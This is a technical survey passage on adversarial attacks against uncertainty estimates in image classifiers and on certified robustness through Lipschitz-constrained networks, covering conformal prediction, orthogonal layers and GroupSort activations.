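Adversarial examples seemed likely to have high uncertainty because researchers suspected that they lie away from the training data, where plausible networks disagree, and because an attacker would have to fool many networks with one change. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) reports that an early detector based on the variance of dropout predictions caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with 1% false alarms. A later attack that lowered the variance as well as changing the label evaded the detector 98% of the time, though it needed notably larger changes to the input.

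Other papers went further and claimed that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. Feng and colleagues examined four such papers that had public code and had not already been refuted. All four applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, once in the network and again in the attack's loss function, so the attack used the wrong gradient.

Each line of work had further errors. Two papers on networks trained with HMC and variational inference attacked them using the average of the sampled networks' gradients, which is weaker than using the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction. Very large scores also caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. The papers reported MNIST accuracy under PGD of 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for variational inference. After Feng and colleagues fixed the attack, accuracy fell to 2.2% and 0.07%.

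A study of dropout networks on photographs of cats and dogs cropped its noisy comparison images incorrectly and let test-batch statistics affect the predictions. After these errors were corrected, its detector did no better than chance. The fourth paper, which proposed an extra training penalty, attacked a single randomly chosen network instead of the averaged prediction. A corrected attack, at the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, reduced accuracy to 0.04%.

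One of the papers on HMC contained a theoretical argument that gradients cancel out over the posterior in the limit of infinite data. Feng and colleagues accept that argument, but their corrected results show that this cancellation doesn't protect networks trained on finite datasets.

### Three tasks under attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four inference methods: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two forms of variational inference, one over the weights and a newer one over the functions the network computes. They attacked the averaged prediction with 40 steps of PGD, using ten sets of weights at each step.

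The networks had three tasks: classifying attacked images, detecting attacked images and detecting images from another dataset. In the second task, half the test images were unchanged and half were attacked. Ideal detection would again score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and rejecting all the unchanged images first 12.5%. This task also included a two-stage attack called PGD+. Its first 40 steps change the label and the next 40 lower the uncertainty, all within the original ε-ball.

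| Method | Accuracy under PGD, MNIST | Accuracy under PGD, CIFAR-10 | Detection score under PGD+, MNIST | Detection score under PGD+, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | not run | 60.2% | not run |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 4.23% | 27.3% | 19.7% |
| Variational, over weights | 0.64% | 5.25% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Variational, over functions | 0.60% | 5.18% | 17.5% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary network | 1.10% | 4.74% | not run | not run |

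The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary one at classifying images. Most were also far worse than chance at detecting attacks, because they gave attacked images lower uncertainty than unchanged ones. HMC detected attacks somewhat better than chance on digits but scored only 41% on pictures of clothing. It beat the approximate methods on both datasets, so more faithful inference may help. However, these HMC networks had only about 100,000 weights, and nobody knows how larger ones would perform.

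Plain PGD, which ignores uncertainty, was often enough to defeat detection. It keeps raising the loss, which pushes the image past the boundary and well into the region of the wrong class, where the networks agree. Suppose it alters a photograph of a dog until the two networks in the example above give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97. The total entropy is then 0.14 bits, lower than for the clear photograph of a cat, and the system answers "cat". FGSM, a single-step attack, usually doesn't push the image that far, and detection scores against it on MNIST were between 75% and 89%. Testing only weak attacks could therefore easily lead researchers to conclude that uncertainty exposes adversarial examples.

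To test how well the methods recognise unfamiliar images, Feng and colleagues altered only the images from the other dataset to make them look familiar. Scores on the mix of digits and clothing fell from about 84% to 47% for HMC and to between 15% and 20% for the other methods. For CIFAR-10 networks shown photographs of house numbers, scores fell from about 79% to 15%. The methods can recognise unfamiliar inputs, but this ability depends on nobody tampering with those inputs.

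### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate alone

An attacker can do harm by changing a model's uncertainty without changing its label. Ledda and colleagues consider a doctor who uses a model's uncertainty to decide which tumour scans need a closer look. Raising the uncertainty on every scan would overload the doctor with unnecessary work, and lowering it would hide the doubtful cases. Their experiments covered attacks that lower uncertainty.

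The most effective version, called the stabilizing attack, raises the probability of the class that already has the highest average probability across the sampled networks. This moves all their predictions towards the same class, which lowers both the entropy and the variance. Accuracy on the attacked images doesn't fall, so checking the labels alone would not reveal the attack.

Deep ensembles, the gold standard when there is no attacker, were the least robust in this test. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the attack cut the variance of a five-network ensemble to around 10⁻⁶. For networks trained with dropout, which started from similar uncertainty, the variance stayed around 10⁻⁴. Monte Carlo dropout was the most robust method overall, though attacks still greatly reduced its uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues suggest that larger ensembles might hold up better but would require more computation.

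*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extended such attacks to nearly any Bayesian model, including models that predict numbers. One attack moves a chosen average, such as the predicted value or the entropy, towards a target. Another moves the whole predictive distribution towards one the attacker specifies, so the attacker can choose both the prediction and its confidence. Both attacks need only samples from the model's predictions and the gradients at those samples, so they can be used even when the posterior has no closed form.

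One test case shows why Bayesian uncertainty may not change when someone tampers with an input. The model predicts a number from two inputs with true coefficients −1 and 2, and it has 700 training points. Moving the inputs by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 can shift the prediction by up to 0.5 × √5, or about 1.1. The predictive variance stays very close to 1, the noise variance, because 700 points determine the coefficients accurately. The model's uncertainty comes from its coefficients and the noise, and tampering with an ordinary-looking input affects neither.

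### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that a good detector of attacked images can be converted into a robust classifier. Feng and colleagues cite this result as a reason to scrutinise claims about detection as closely as claims about robust classification, even though detection sounds easier.

Suppose a classifier that may reject inputs is robust at distance ε around an image x. This means that it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. We can use it to build a second classifier that never rejects. Given an input z, the second classifier searches all points within ε/2 of z for one that the first classifier accepts, and returns the label the first classifier gives that point.

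If an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce z, the search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of z. Any accepted point it finds is also within ε/2 of z and so within ε of x, which makes its label correct. The second classifier is therefore robust at ε/2.

A detector that handled 95% of CIFAR-10 images in this way at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 4/255. A claim of near-perfect detection is therefore almost as strong as a claim of near-perfect robust classification. The result doesn't rule out detectors that outperform every practical classifier, because the search over the whole ball would take far too long to run in practice.

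### Uncertainty in adversarially trained networks

The networks in these experiments had no adversarial training, but it can be combined with measuring uncertainty. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) measure the range of entropies that an attacker can produce by altering an image within its ε-ball. They argue that adversarial training narrows this range by raising its minimum and lowering its maximum.

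With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary. A network that keeps attacked images from reaching the boundary also keeps their entropy below the maximum. The argument about the lower end concerns what the network learns to predict. Suppose that images of a certain kind are cats with probability z. Ordinary training on unlimited data leads the network to predict exactly z. If an attacker can move the predicted probability by β in either direction, the best prediction becomes

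α = z − β(2z − 1)

which is closer to one half. For z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. An attacker who wants the network to appear certain has further to go.

Ledda and colleagues report that tests on 23 robust networks from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, support their analysis. A drawback of the protection is that the network is also underconfident on unaltered images. The derivation also takes the attacker's strength β as given and covers only data uncertainty. Selective prediction requires errors to have higher entropy than correct answers, and a narrower range of entropies doesn't ensure this.

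Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested this in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* by training networks with six existing forms of adversarial training under identical conditions and scoring them as selective classifiers. Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly, averaged over every level of coverage and given here in percent. Lower is better, and the score depends on both the model's accuracy and how well its uncertainty ranks the errors.

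More robust networks did not reliably have better uncertainty estimates. On CIFAR-10, the recent method IKL-AT reached 69.90% accuracy, averaged over unchanged images and images under AutoAttack, compared with 68.05% for standard adversarial training, but its AUGRC was slightly worse, at 8.00 against 7.85. In another comparison, three strong methods classified about half the attacked images correctly. To keep the error rate on their answers at 5%, they could answer only 18% to 26% of those images.

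As a remedy, Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which applies adversarial training to the Dirichlet parameters. For each training image, PGD searches for the change that moves the logarithms of the α's furthest. The network then learns to fit the label on the original image and to keep the logarithms for the changed image close to those for the original. If no logarithm moves by more than ρ, no class probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), so both the predicted label and the entropy stay fairly stable. But PGD may miss the worst change, so training doesn't guarantee any particular ρ.

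EV-AT reached an average accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52. TRADES-AWP, a version of TRADES that also perturbs the weights during training, had the best earlier trade-off, with 70.29% and 7.68. EV-AT also took about a third less time per epoch. Its advantage in accuracy came largely from unchanged images. With basic data augmentation, it scored 88.2% on these images and 55.4% under AutoAttack, while IKL-AT scored 85.0% and 56.2%. Without the alignment of clean and attacked parameters, EV-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell to about 1%.

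These results may make all the methods look better than they are, because PGD and AutoAttack are designed to change the predicted label, not the uncertainty score. In the benchmark, a PGD attack with 100 steps fooled IKL-AT on about four percentage points fewer images than AutoAttack did, yet with one kind of data augmentation it raised the AUGRC on attacked images from 12.1 to 14.1, so the errors it caused must have been more confident. A two-stage attack like PGD+ could well do more damage.

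### Conformal prediction under attack

A model can return several possible labels instead of abstaining completely. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label at a chosen rate, say 90%, whatever the underlying model. It needs a nonconformity score s(x, y) that is large when label y seems a poor fit for image x, such as one minus the predicted probability of y.

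To calibrate the method, the user computes this score for the true labels of, say, 99 images that the model has not trained on, and sets the threshold q to the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among theirs. So at least 90% of the time, that score is among the lowest 90 and the prediction set contains the true label.

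The guarantee holds only on average over images. As Gillis and Trappenberg stress, coverage may be much lower for a particular class or subgroup, and the guarantee fails if new images come from a different source. An attacker creates such a difference by altering the new images but not the calibration images.

A Lipschitz bound can restore the guarantee, as Massena and colleagues show in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025). If the nonconformity score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, an attacker who moves the image by at most ε can raise the true label's score by at most Lε. The remedy is to raise the threshold by the same amount and include every label with

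s(x + δ, y) ≤ q + Lε

If the true label scores at most q on the original image, it scores at most q + Lε on the attacked image. The prediction set therefore still contains the true label at least 90% of the time under every attack within ε, including attacks on the uncertainty estimate.

Raising the threshold makes the sets larger. Suppose that a classifier with ten classes gives probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.27 for dog, 0.21 for frog, 0.08 for deer and very little for the rest, and that q is 0.75. The nonconformity scores of the first four are 0.60, 0.73, 0.79 and 0.92, so the ordinary set is {cat, dog}. If L is 1 and ε is 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.80 and the set grows to three labels. If L is 10, the threshold is 1.25 and the set contains all ten classes, so it still has the promised coverage but rules nothing out.

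An attacker can also enlarge the sets by lowering the scores of wrong labels. Each score can fall by at most Lε, so a label can enter the robust set only if its score on the original image was at most q + 2Lε. With L = 1, that limit is 0.85, which still excludes deer. Small sets therefore require a network that has a small Lipschitz constant and separates the classes well.

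## The case for guarantees by construction: Lipschitz-constrained networks

Once a network has a small, known Lipschitz constant, the margin from one forward pass is enough to compute a certificate. The calculation needs no attack, verifier or random sampling. It doesn't need the true label either, so it works on any image the network receives in use. Brau and colleagues describe a single forward pass as the least computation currently known to provide such a guarantee.

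Ordinary networks usually have a finite Lipschitz constant too, but its exact value is unknown, and the estimates that are practical to compute are far too high. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz because its constant is at most 1, whatever weights training produces.

### The certificate and its proof

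The certificate in its usual form comes from Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Let F(x) be the list of scores for an input x, L the Lipschitz constant of F in the ℓ2 norm, and M(x) the margin. Then no change δ can alter the predicted class if

‖δ‖₂ < M(x) / (√2 · L)

To prove this, let y be the predicted class and j any other class. The change δ shifts the scores by Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x), and by the definition of L the length of Δ is at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead of y over j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a given length of Δ, the lead shrinks most when y's score falls by some amount s, j's score rises by s, and all other scores stay put. The length of Δ is then √(s² + s²) = √2 · s, while the lead shrinks by 2s, which is √2 times that length. So in every case

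|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

The lead starts at M(x) or more, so it stays positive if the right-hand side is smaller than M(x). This holds for every other class j, so y keeps the highest score.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives "cat" a score of 2.1 and "dog" 1.2, with all other classes lower. The margin is 0.9, so the radius is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. This is large enough to cover perturbations of size up to 108/255 (about 0.42), but not up to 1. With L = 10, the same scores would give a radius of only 0.064. Shrinking the scores to lower L doesn't increase the radius, because dividing every score by ten divides both L and the margin by ten.

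For the ℓp norm, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the ℓ∞ norm the factor is 2, because every score can change by the full L‖δ‖∞ at once. L must then also be measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and a network with a small constant in one norm may have a large one in another.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version for networks that end in a linear layer. If w_y and w_j are that layer's weights for classes y and j, and L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it, an input change δ can shrink the lead of y over j by at most L′ · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. For a given lead, the radius is therefore larger when the two classes have similar weights.

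A certificate is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and the true distance can be much larger. With two classes, a network needs only one score F(x), positive for one class and negative for the other, and the certified radius is |F(x)|/L. If L is 1 and the gradient of F has norm 1 around the boundary, |F(x)| equals the distance for inputs near the boundary, so no larger radius can be certified. Where the gradient is smaller, the certificate underestimates the distance. A good 1-Lipschitz network therefore needs gradient norms close to 1.

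### Why multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a poor bound

Amplification multiplies from layer to layer, as in the bounds for AlexNet, so for K layers

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K

A linear layer computes Wx + b from a weight matrix W and a list of constants b. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the layer's Lipschitz constant. A program can estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly applies W and its transpose Wᵀ to a random vector until the vector lines up with the most stretched direction. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give rules for two layers that run side by side, with constants L₁ and L₂. The combined constant is L₁ + L₂ if the network adds the layers'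 outputs, and √(L₁² + L₂²) if it joins them into one longer list.

The product is a valid bound, but it is tight only if every layer receives the difference in the direction that it stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 4 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 4, so the product is 16. Together they multiply both inputs by 2, so the true constant is 2.

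The gap is larger still in trained networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested an ordinary network and found that the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a similar ratio for another trained network, with a product of 727 and a largest observed value of 19.28. These ratios may overstate the looseness, because the steepest slope found is only a lower bound on the true constant. But Tsuzuku and colleagues also ran an attack, and the smallest successful change was less than twice as long as the slopes near each image implied, so most of the gap between certificate and attack came from the product.

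Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Syed and Hu (2025) note in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, but some methods give tighter bounds than the product of the layers' norms. Unlike the product, the best known of these methods, LipSDP, uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. It expresses this fact as one large matrix condition with an adjustable number for every unit in the network, and an optimiser searches for the numbers that give the smallest valid L. This is slow for large networks. Syed and Hu show that the product corresponds to one choice of those numbers, and they derive formulas for better choices that need no optimiser.

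Some researchers have built the matrix condition into training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) presents one such method. The computation needed for its main step grows with the cube of the number of units, so the paper also proposes a version that needs less computation and checks each layer separately on random low-dimensional projections.

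A tighter estimate cannot enlarge the certificate much if the true constant is large. The more common approach is to choose layers for which the simple product bound is already tight. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. All its singular values are 1, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is the exact Lipschitz constant for a chain of these linear layers.

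### Two classifiers at one image

Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary 56-layer network, ResNet-56, with a 1-Lipschitz classifier on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 when they moved the image in the direction in which the margin falls fastest. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

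The constrained network has a margin thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, yet it is provably stable at more than three times the distance at which the ResNet failed. The certificate formula also implies that the ResNet's Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103, because the ResNet lost a margin of 10.2 within a distance of 0.07. This single image shows why a confident score from an ordinary network is no evidence of robustness, though it can't show how the two networks compare on average.

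### Adding a penalty during training

The simplest way to get nearly orthogonal weights is to ask for them in the loss. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, add a term for each weight matrix:

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The double bars here mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero exactly when WᵀW = I. Brau and colleagues point out that with a learning rate and β of one half, a gradient step on the penalty alone replaces W by

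W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW))

which is one round of a much older procedure for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, the Björck–Bowie algorithm. Each singular value σ becomes σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 moves to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four rounds, so the method converges very fast when nothing else interferes.

During training, though, the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality at every step, and running many rounds of orthogonalization after each update takes too much computation. The matrices therefore end up only close to orthogonal, and singular values slightly above 1 multiply across layers. If each of 20 layers has a largest singular value of 1.05, the product is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65. Certificates based on the measured values of the finished layers, with L = 2.65, are still valid, but their radii are 62% smaller than with L = 1.

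### Orthogonal weights from a formula

Reparameterization guarantees that a layer is 1-Lipschitz. The optimiser adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer uses the weight matrix W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a fixed formula that makes the layer 1-Lipschitz for every θ. Ordinary gradient descent works because θ can take any value. After training, the user computes W once and stores it, so a dense layer (one that connects every input to every output) runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

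Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, used a nineteenth-century formula for Φ:

A = θ − θᵀ,  W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Here is the calculation for a 2×2 matrix, with a semicolon between rows:

1. Start from any free matrix, say θ = (0.3, 0.9; 0.4, −0.2).
2. Subtract its transpose to get A = (0, 0.5; −0.5, 0). Such a matrix is skew-symmetric: its transpose is −A.
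3. Invert I + A = (1, 0.5; −0.5, 1), which gives (0.8, −0.4; 0.4, 0.8).
4. Multiply by I − A = (1, −0.5; 0.5, 1) to get W = (0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6).

The columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so W is orthogonal. It rotates every input by about 53°. For example, (1, 2) becomes (−1, 2), which has the same length.

The formula gives an orthogonal W for any θ. Because Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of I + A is I − A and vice versa, so WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The two middle factors commute, so the product is I. The inverse in step 3 always exists because the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are all imaginary or zero, so I + A has no zero eigenvalue.

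The Cayley transform can produce every orthogonal matrix except those with an eigenvalue of −1, which in two dimensions are the reflections and the half-turn. Many layers also need rectangular matrices because they have different numbers of inputs and outputs. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes an extension to rectangular matrices with perpendicular columns of length 1. A layer with at least as many outputs as inputs can still preserve every length. A layer with fewer outputs has to discard some directions, so it can only be guaranteed not to enlarge differences.

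Another choice for Φ is the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is also orthogonal whenever A is skew-symmetric. For the A above, it gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29°. A program has to truncate the series, and stopping after A²/2 in this example gives a matrix that stretches every input by a factor of 1.008, slightly above the limit of 1 for a 1-Lipschitz layer.

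Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid such approximations with a formula that needs no series or repeated rounds:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

V is an unconstrained matrix with fewer columns than rows. If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W = (0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6), which reflects every input across the line perpendicular to (1, 2). With more columns, W reverses every direction that the columns span and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. The only matrix to invert is VᵀV, which is small when V has few columns, so the layer needs less time and memory in training than earlier orthogonal layers. One earlier layer, LOT, uses Newton's method to approximate a matrix square root, and Lai and colleagues found that LOT could lose orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic.

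A single block reflector is always symmetric, so it can't represent most rotations. Stacking reflectors helps because two reflections in a row make a rotation. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, deep networks of block reflectors were about as expressive as networks of the older layers.

### Rescaled and residual layers

Exact orthogonality is sufficient for a 1-Lipschitz layer, but not necessary. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derive many layer designs from a single condition. Suppose that for a weight matrix W we can find positive numbers T₁, T₂, … such that, for every input x,

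‖Wx‖² ≤ T₁x₁² + T₂x₂² + …

Dividing column i of W by √Tᵢ then gives a 1-Lipschitz layer, because substituting zᵢ/√Tᵢ for xᵢ turns the right-hand side into ‖z‖².

The crudest choice sets every Tᵢ to the squared spectral norm of W, which divides the whole matrix by its norm. This method, spectral normalisation, limits the largest singular value to 1 but shrinks the others by the same factor. For example, the matrix (2, 0; 0, 0.5) becomes (1, 0; 0, 0.25). Ten such layers shrink a difference in the weak direction by a factor of about a million, and they shrink the gradient used to adjust the early layers in that direction by the same amount.

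Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, choose a separate number for each column. With G = WᵀW, they set

Tᵢ = |Gᵢ₁| + |Gᵢ₂| + …

This satisfies the condition because ‖Wx‖² is the sum of all terms Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, and the absolute value of each product xᵢxⱼ is at most (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2. The layer is called AOL. For the matrix (2, 0; 0, 0.5), G is diagonal, T is (4, 0.25), and the rescaled matrix is the identity, which is orthogonal.

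AOL makes W exactly orthogonal only if its columns are already perpendicular. For W = (1, 1; 0, 1), the rescaled matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41, hardly better than the 1 and 0.38 from spectral normalisation. However, Prach and Lampert found that training brings the matrices close to orthogonal. Araujo and colleagues proved that, of all the scalings this kind of estimate can justify, AOL's brings W closest to an orthogonal matrix.

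The same numbers Tᵢ also make a residual layer safe. Residual layers add their input back to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Normally this is bad for the Lipschitz constant, because a layer x + F(x) could have a constant as large as 1 plus that of F. Araujo and colleagues use the form

h(x) = x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where T is the diagonal matrix of the Tᵢ, and prove that it is 1-Lipschitz. In the simplest case, with one input, W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x). That is x for negative inputs and −x for positive ones, so its slope is always 1 or −1. In general, the layer takes one downhill step on a convex, bowl-shaped function, and the step is short enough that two points can't end up further apart than they began.

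An earlier layer of this form, CPL, sets every Tᵢ to the squared spectral norm. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) of Araujo and colleagues uses a more flexible version of the AOL numbers, Tᵢ = Σⱼ |Gᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ, with positive weights q that are also learned during training. Every valid T yields one plain layer and one residual layer, so researchers can design new layers by finding new values of T that satisfy the condition.

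### Convolutions

Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. A convolution is a linear map, but making its kernel orthogonal doesn't make the whole map orthogonal. For example, a kernel might multiply each pixel in a row by 0.6 and its right-hand neighbour by 0.8, then add the two. The vector (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but the output is 1.4 times as large as the input on a row where all pixels are equal, and 0.2 times as large on a row that alternates between 1 and −1.

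Those two rows have the lowest and the highest spatial frequency. A convolution treats each frequency independently, provided that it wraps around at the image's edges. Trockman and Kolter use this to turn one huge problem into many small ones:

1. Apply the Fourier transform to the image and the kernel, which splits both into frequencies.
2. At each frequency, the kernel is now a small matrix of complex numbers with one row and one column per channel (a channel is one layer of the image, such as its red values, or a feature map deeper in the network). Apply the Cayley transform to each of these matrices.
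3. Multiply each frequency of the image by its orthogonal matrix.
4. Transform the result back. It contains only real numbers.

The Fourier transform preserves lengths, so the whole operation does too. Block reflectors and other formulas for dense layers work in the same way. For an image of n × n pixels and c channels, the Cayley version must invert n² matrices of size c × c, so it is much slower than a plain convolution. The orthogonal kernel is also usually as large as the image, so the network multiplies in the frequency domain, which requires two Fourier transforms per layer even after training.

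AOL avoids this by rescaling the original small kernel, so the finished layer is an ordinary convolution. Downsampling is particularly difficult for frequency-domain layers. A convolution that skips every other pixel has no inverse, so Trockman and Kolter instead rearrange pixels into extra channels, which loses no information. Many published designs support only plain 3×3 convolutions, not the strided, grouped and dilated variants that modern image networks use. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, was developed in response.

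### Training on the orthogonal manifold

An optimiser can also start from an orthogonal matrix and take only steps that keep it orthogonal, instead of computing orthogonal weights from unconstrained ones. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices, so an ordinary gradient step, which follows a straight line, leaves the surface.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, a design that they scaled to over a billion weights, remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface and then follow the surface itself. If W is the current matrix and G the ordinary gradient, the method has two steps:

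1. Compute the tangent gradient, g = G − W · sym(WᵀG), where sym(B) = (B + Bᵀ)/2. This is the steepest direction along the surface.
2. Replace W by W · exp(−α Wᵀg), where α is the step size. The matrix Wᵀg is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W.

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, G = (1, 2; 0, 3) and α = 0.1. A plain gradient step gives (0.9, −0.2; 0, 0.7), which is not orthogonal. The tangent gradient is (0, 1; −1, 0), which is the rotational part of G without the part that stretches. The exponential turns it into a rotation by 0.1 radians, (0.995, −0.100; 0.100, 0.995).

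Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, so the matrix inside the exponential is small and the first few terms of the series are nearly exact. In the example above, stopping after the cubic term changes lengths by about four parts in a million. The same approximation may be inaccurate in layers that apply the exponential to the whole parameter matrix, because that matrix need not be small. To keep errors from accumulating, Hu and colleagues reset all singular values to exactly 1 after each pass through the training data. Their truncated series adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

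Brau and colleagues know of no way to take such steps directly on a convolution kernel. Hu and colleagues avoid kernels by shifting some channels one pixel left, right, up or down, leaving the rest in place, and then mixing the channels at each position with orthogonal matrices. Both operations preserve lengths. Hu and colleagues also prove that using shifts is less restrictive than it seems. A convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, and such a kernel only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign.

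Attention is harder to replace. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use it to combine information from different parts of the input. It computes weights from the input and then multiplies the same input by those weights. The result has no finite Lipschitz constant, just as the function x² has none because its slope keeps growing with x. One of the existing substitutes uses distances instead of products, but its bound gets worse as the input gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

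### Why ReLU wastes the budget

Linear layers with orthogonal weights preserve the length of every vector, but ReLU does not. This limits what the network can compute. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that if a plain stack of layers uses ReLU and weight matrices with spectral norm at most 1, and its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, then it computes a linear function.

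By the chain rule, the slope of the network is a product of its weight matrices and the slopes of its ReLUs, which are 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. None of these factors can lengthen the gradient as it passes back through the network, so its final length can be 1 only if none of them shortens it. A ReLU with a negative input sets its part of the gradient to 0, so every unit that affects the output must have a positive input everywhere. But a ReLU whose input is always positive returns that input unchanged, which makes the network linear.

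The absolute value |x| is the simplest example of this problem. It isn't linear, but its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Without norm limits, a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two results. Each layer has norm √2, so the product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, although the true constant is 1. If we scale both layers down to norm 1, the network computes |x|/2, and every certified radius is half as large as it should be.

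Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the numbers in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, the operation has the name MaxMin. It can compute the absolute value within the limits:

1. Map x to (x/√2, −x/√2). This layer has norm 1.
2. Sort the pair with the larger number first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
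3. Multiply by the weights (1/√2, −1/√2), which also have norm 1. The result is |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

They also proved that if a network with norm-limited weights computes a function whose gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices can be replaced with ones whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function. For such functions, requiring orthogonal weights therefore does not reduce what the network can express.

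To compare activation functions, Anil and colleagues trained networks on tasks where the best possible 1-Lipschitz function is a cone and scores 1. Networks with seven layers and 512 inputs scored 0.49 with ReLU, 0.88 with MaxMin and 1.00 when they sorted each whole layer. ReLU networks got worse as the number of inputs grew, and extra layers helped only a little. ReLU also fell short on real data, in networks for handwritten digits that were allowed a Lipschitz constant of up to 10. The slopes of the ReLU networks reached only about 8, while the GroupSort networks came much closer to the limit.

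### Which functions a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

1-Lipschitz networks cannot approximate a function steeper than 1, so it is more useful to ask whether they can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Classical universal approximation theorems don't show that they can, because the constructions in those theorems use large weights.

Anil and colleagues answered the question with a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximation. Take a set of 1-Lipschitz functions on a compact (closed and bounded) region, and suppose it has two properties:

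- For any two functions in the set, their maximum and their minimum are also in it.
- For any two points, and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the set takes those values there.

Then the set contains functions as close as we like to any 1-Lipschitz function g. For a fixed point u and each other point v, the set contains a function that agrees with g at both. The minimum of enough of these functions still equals g at u and is nowhere noticeably above g. The maximum of such minimums for many points u is nowhere noticeably above or below g.

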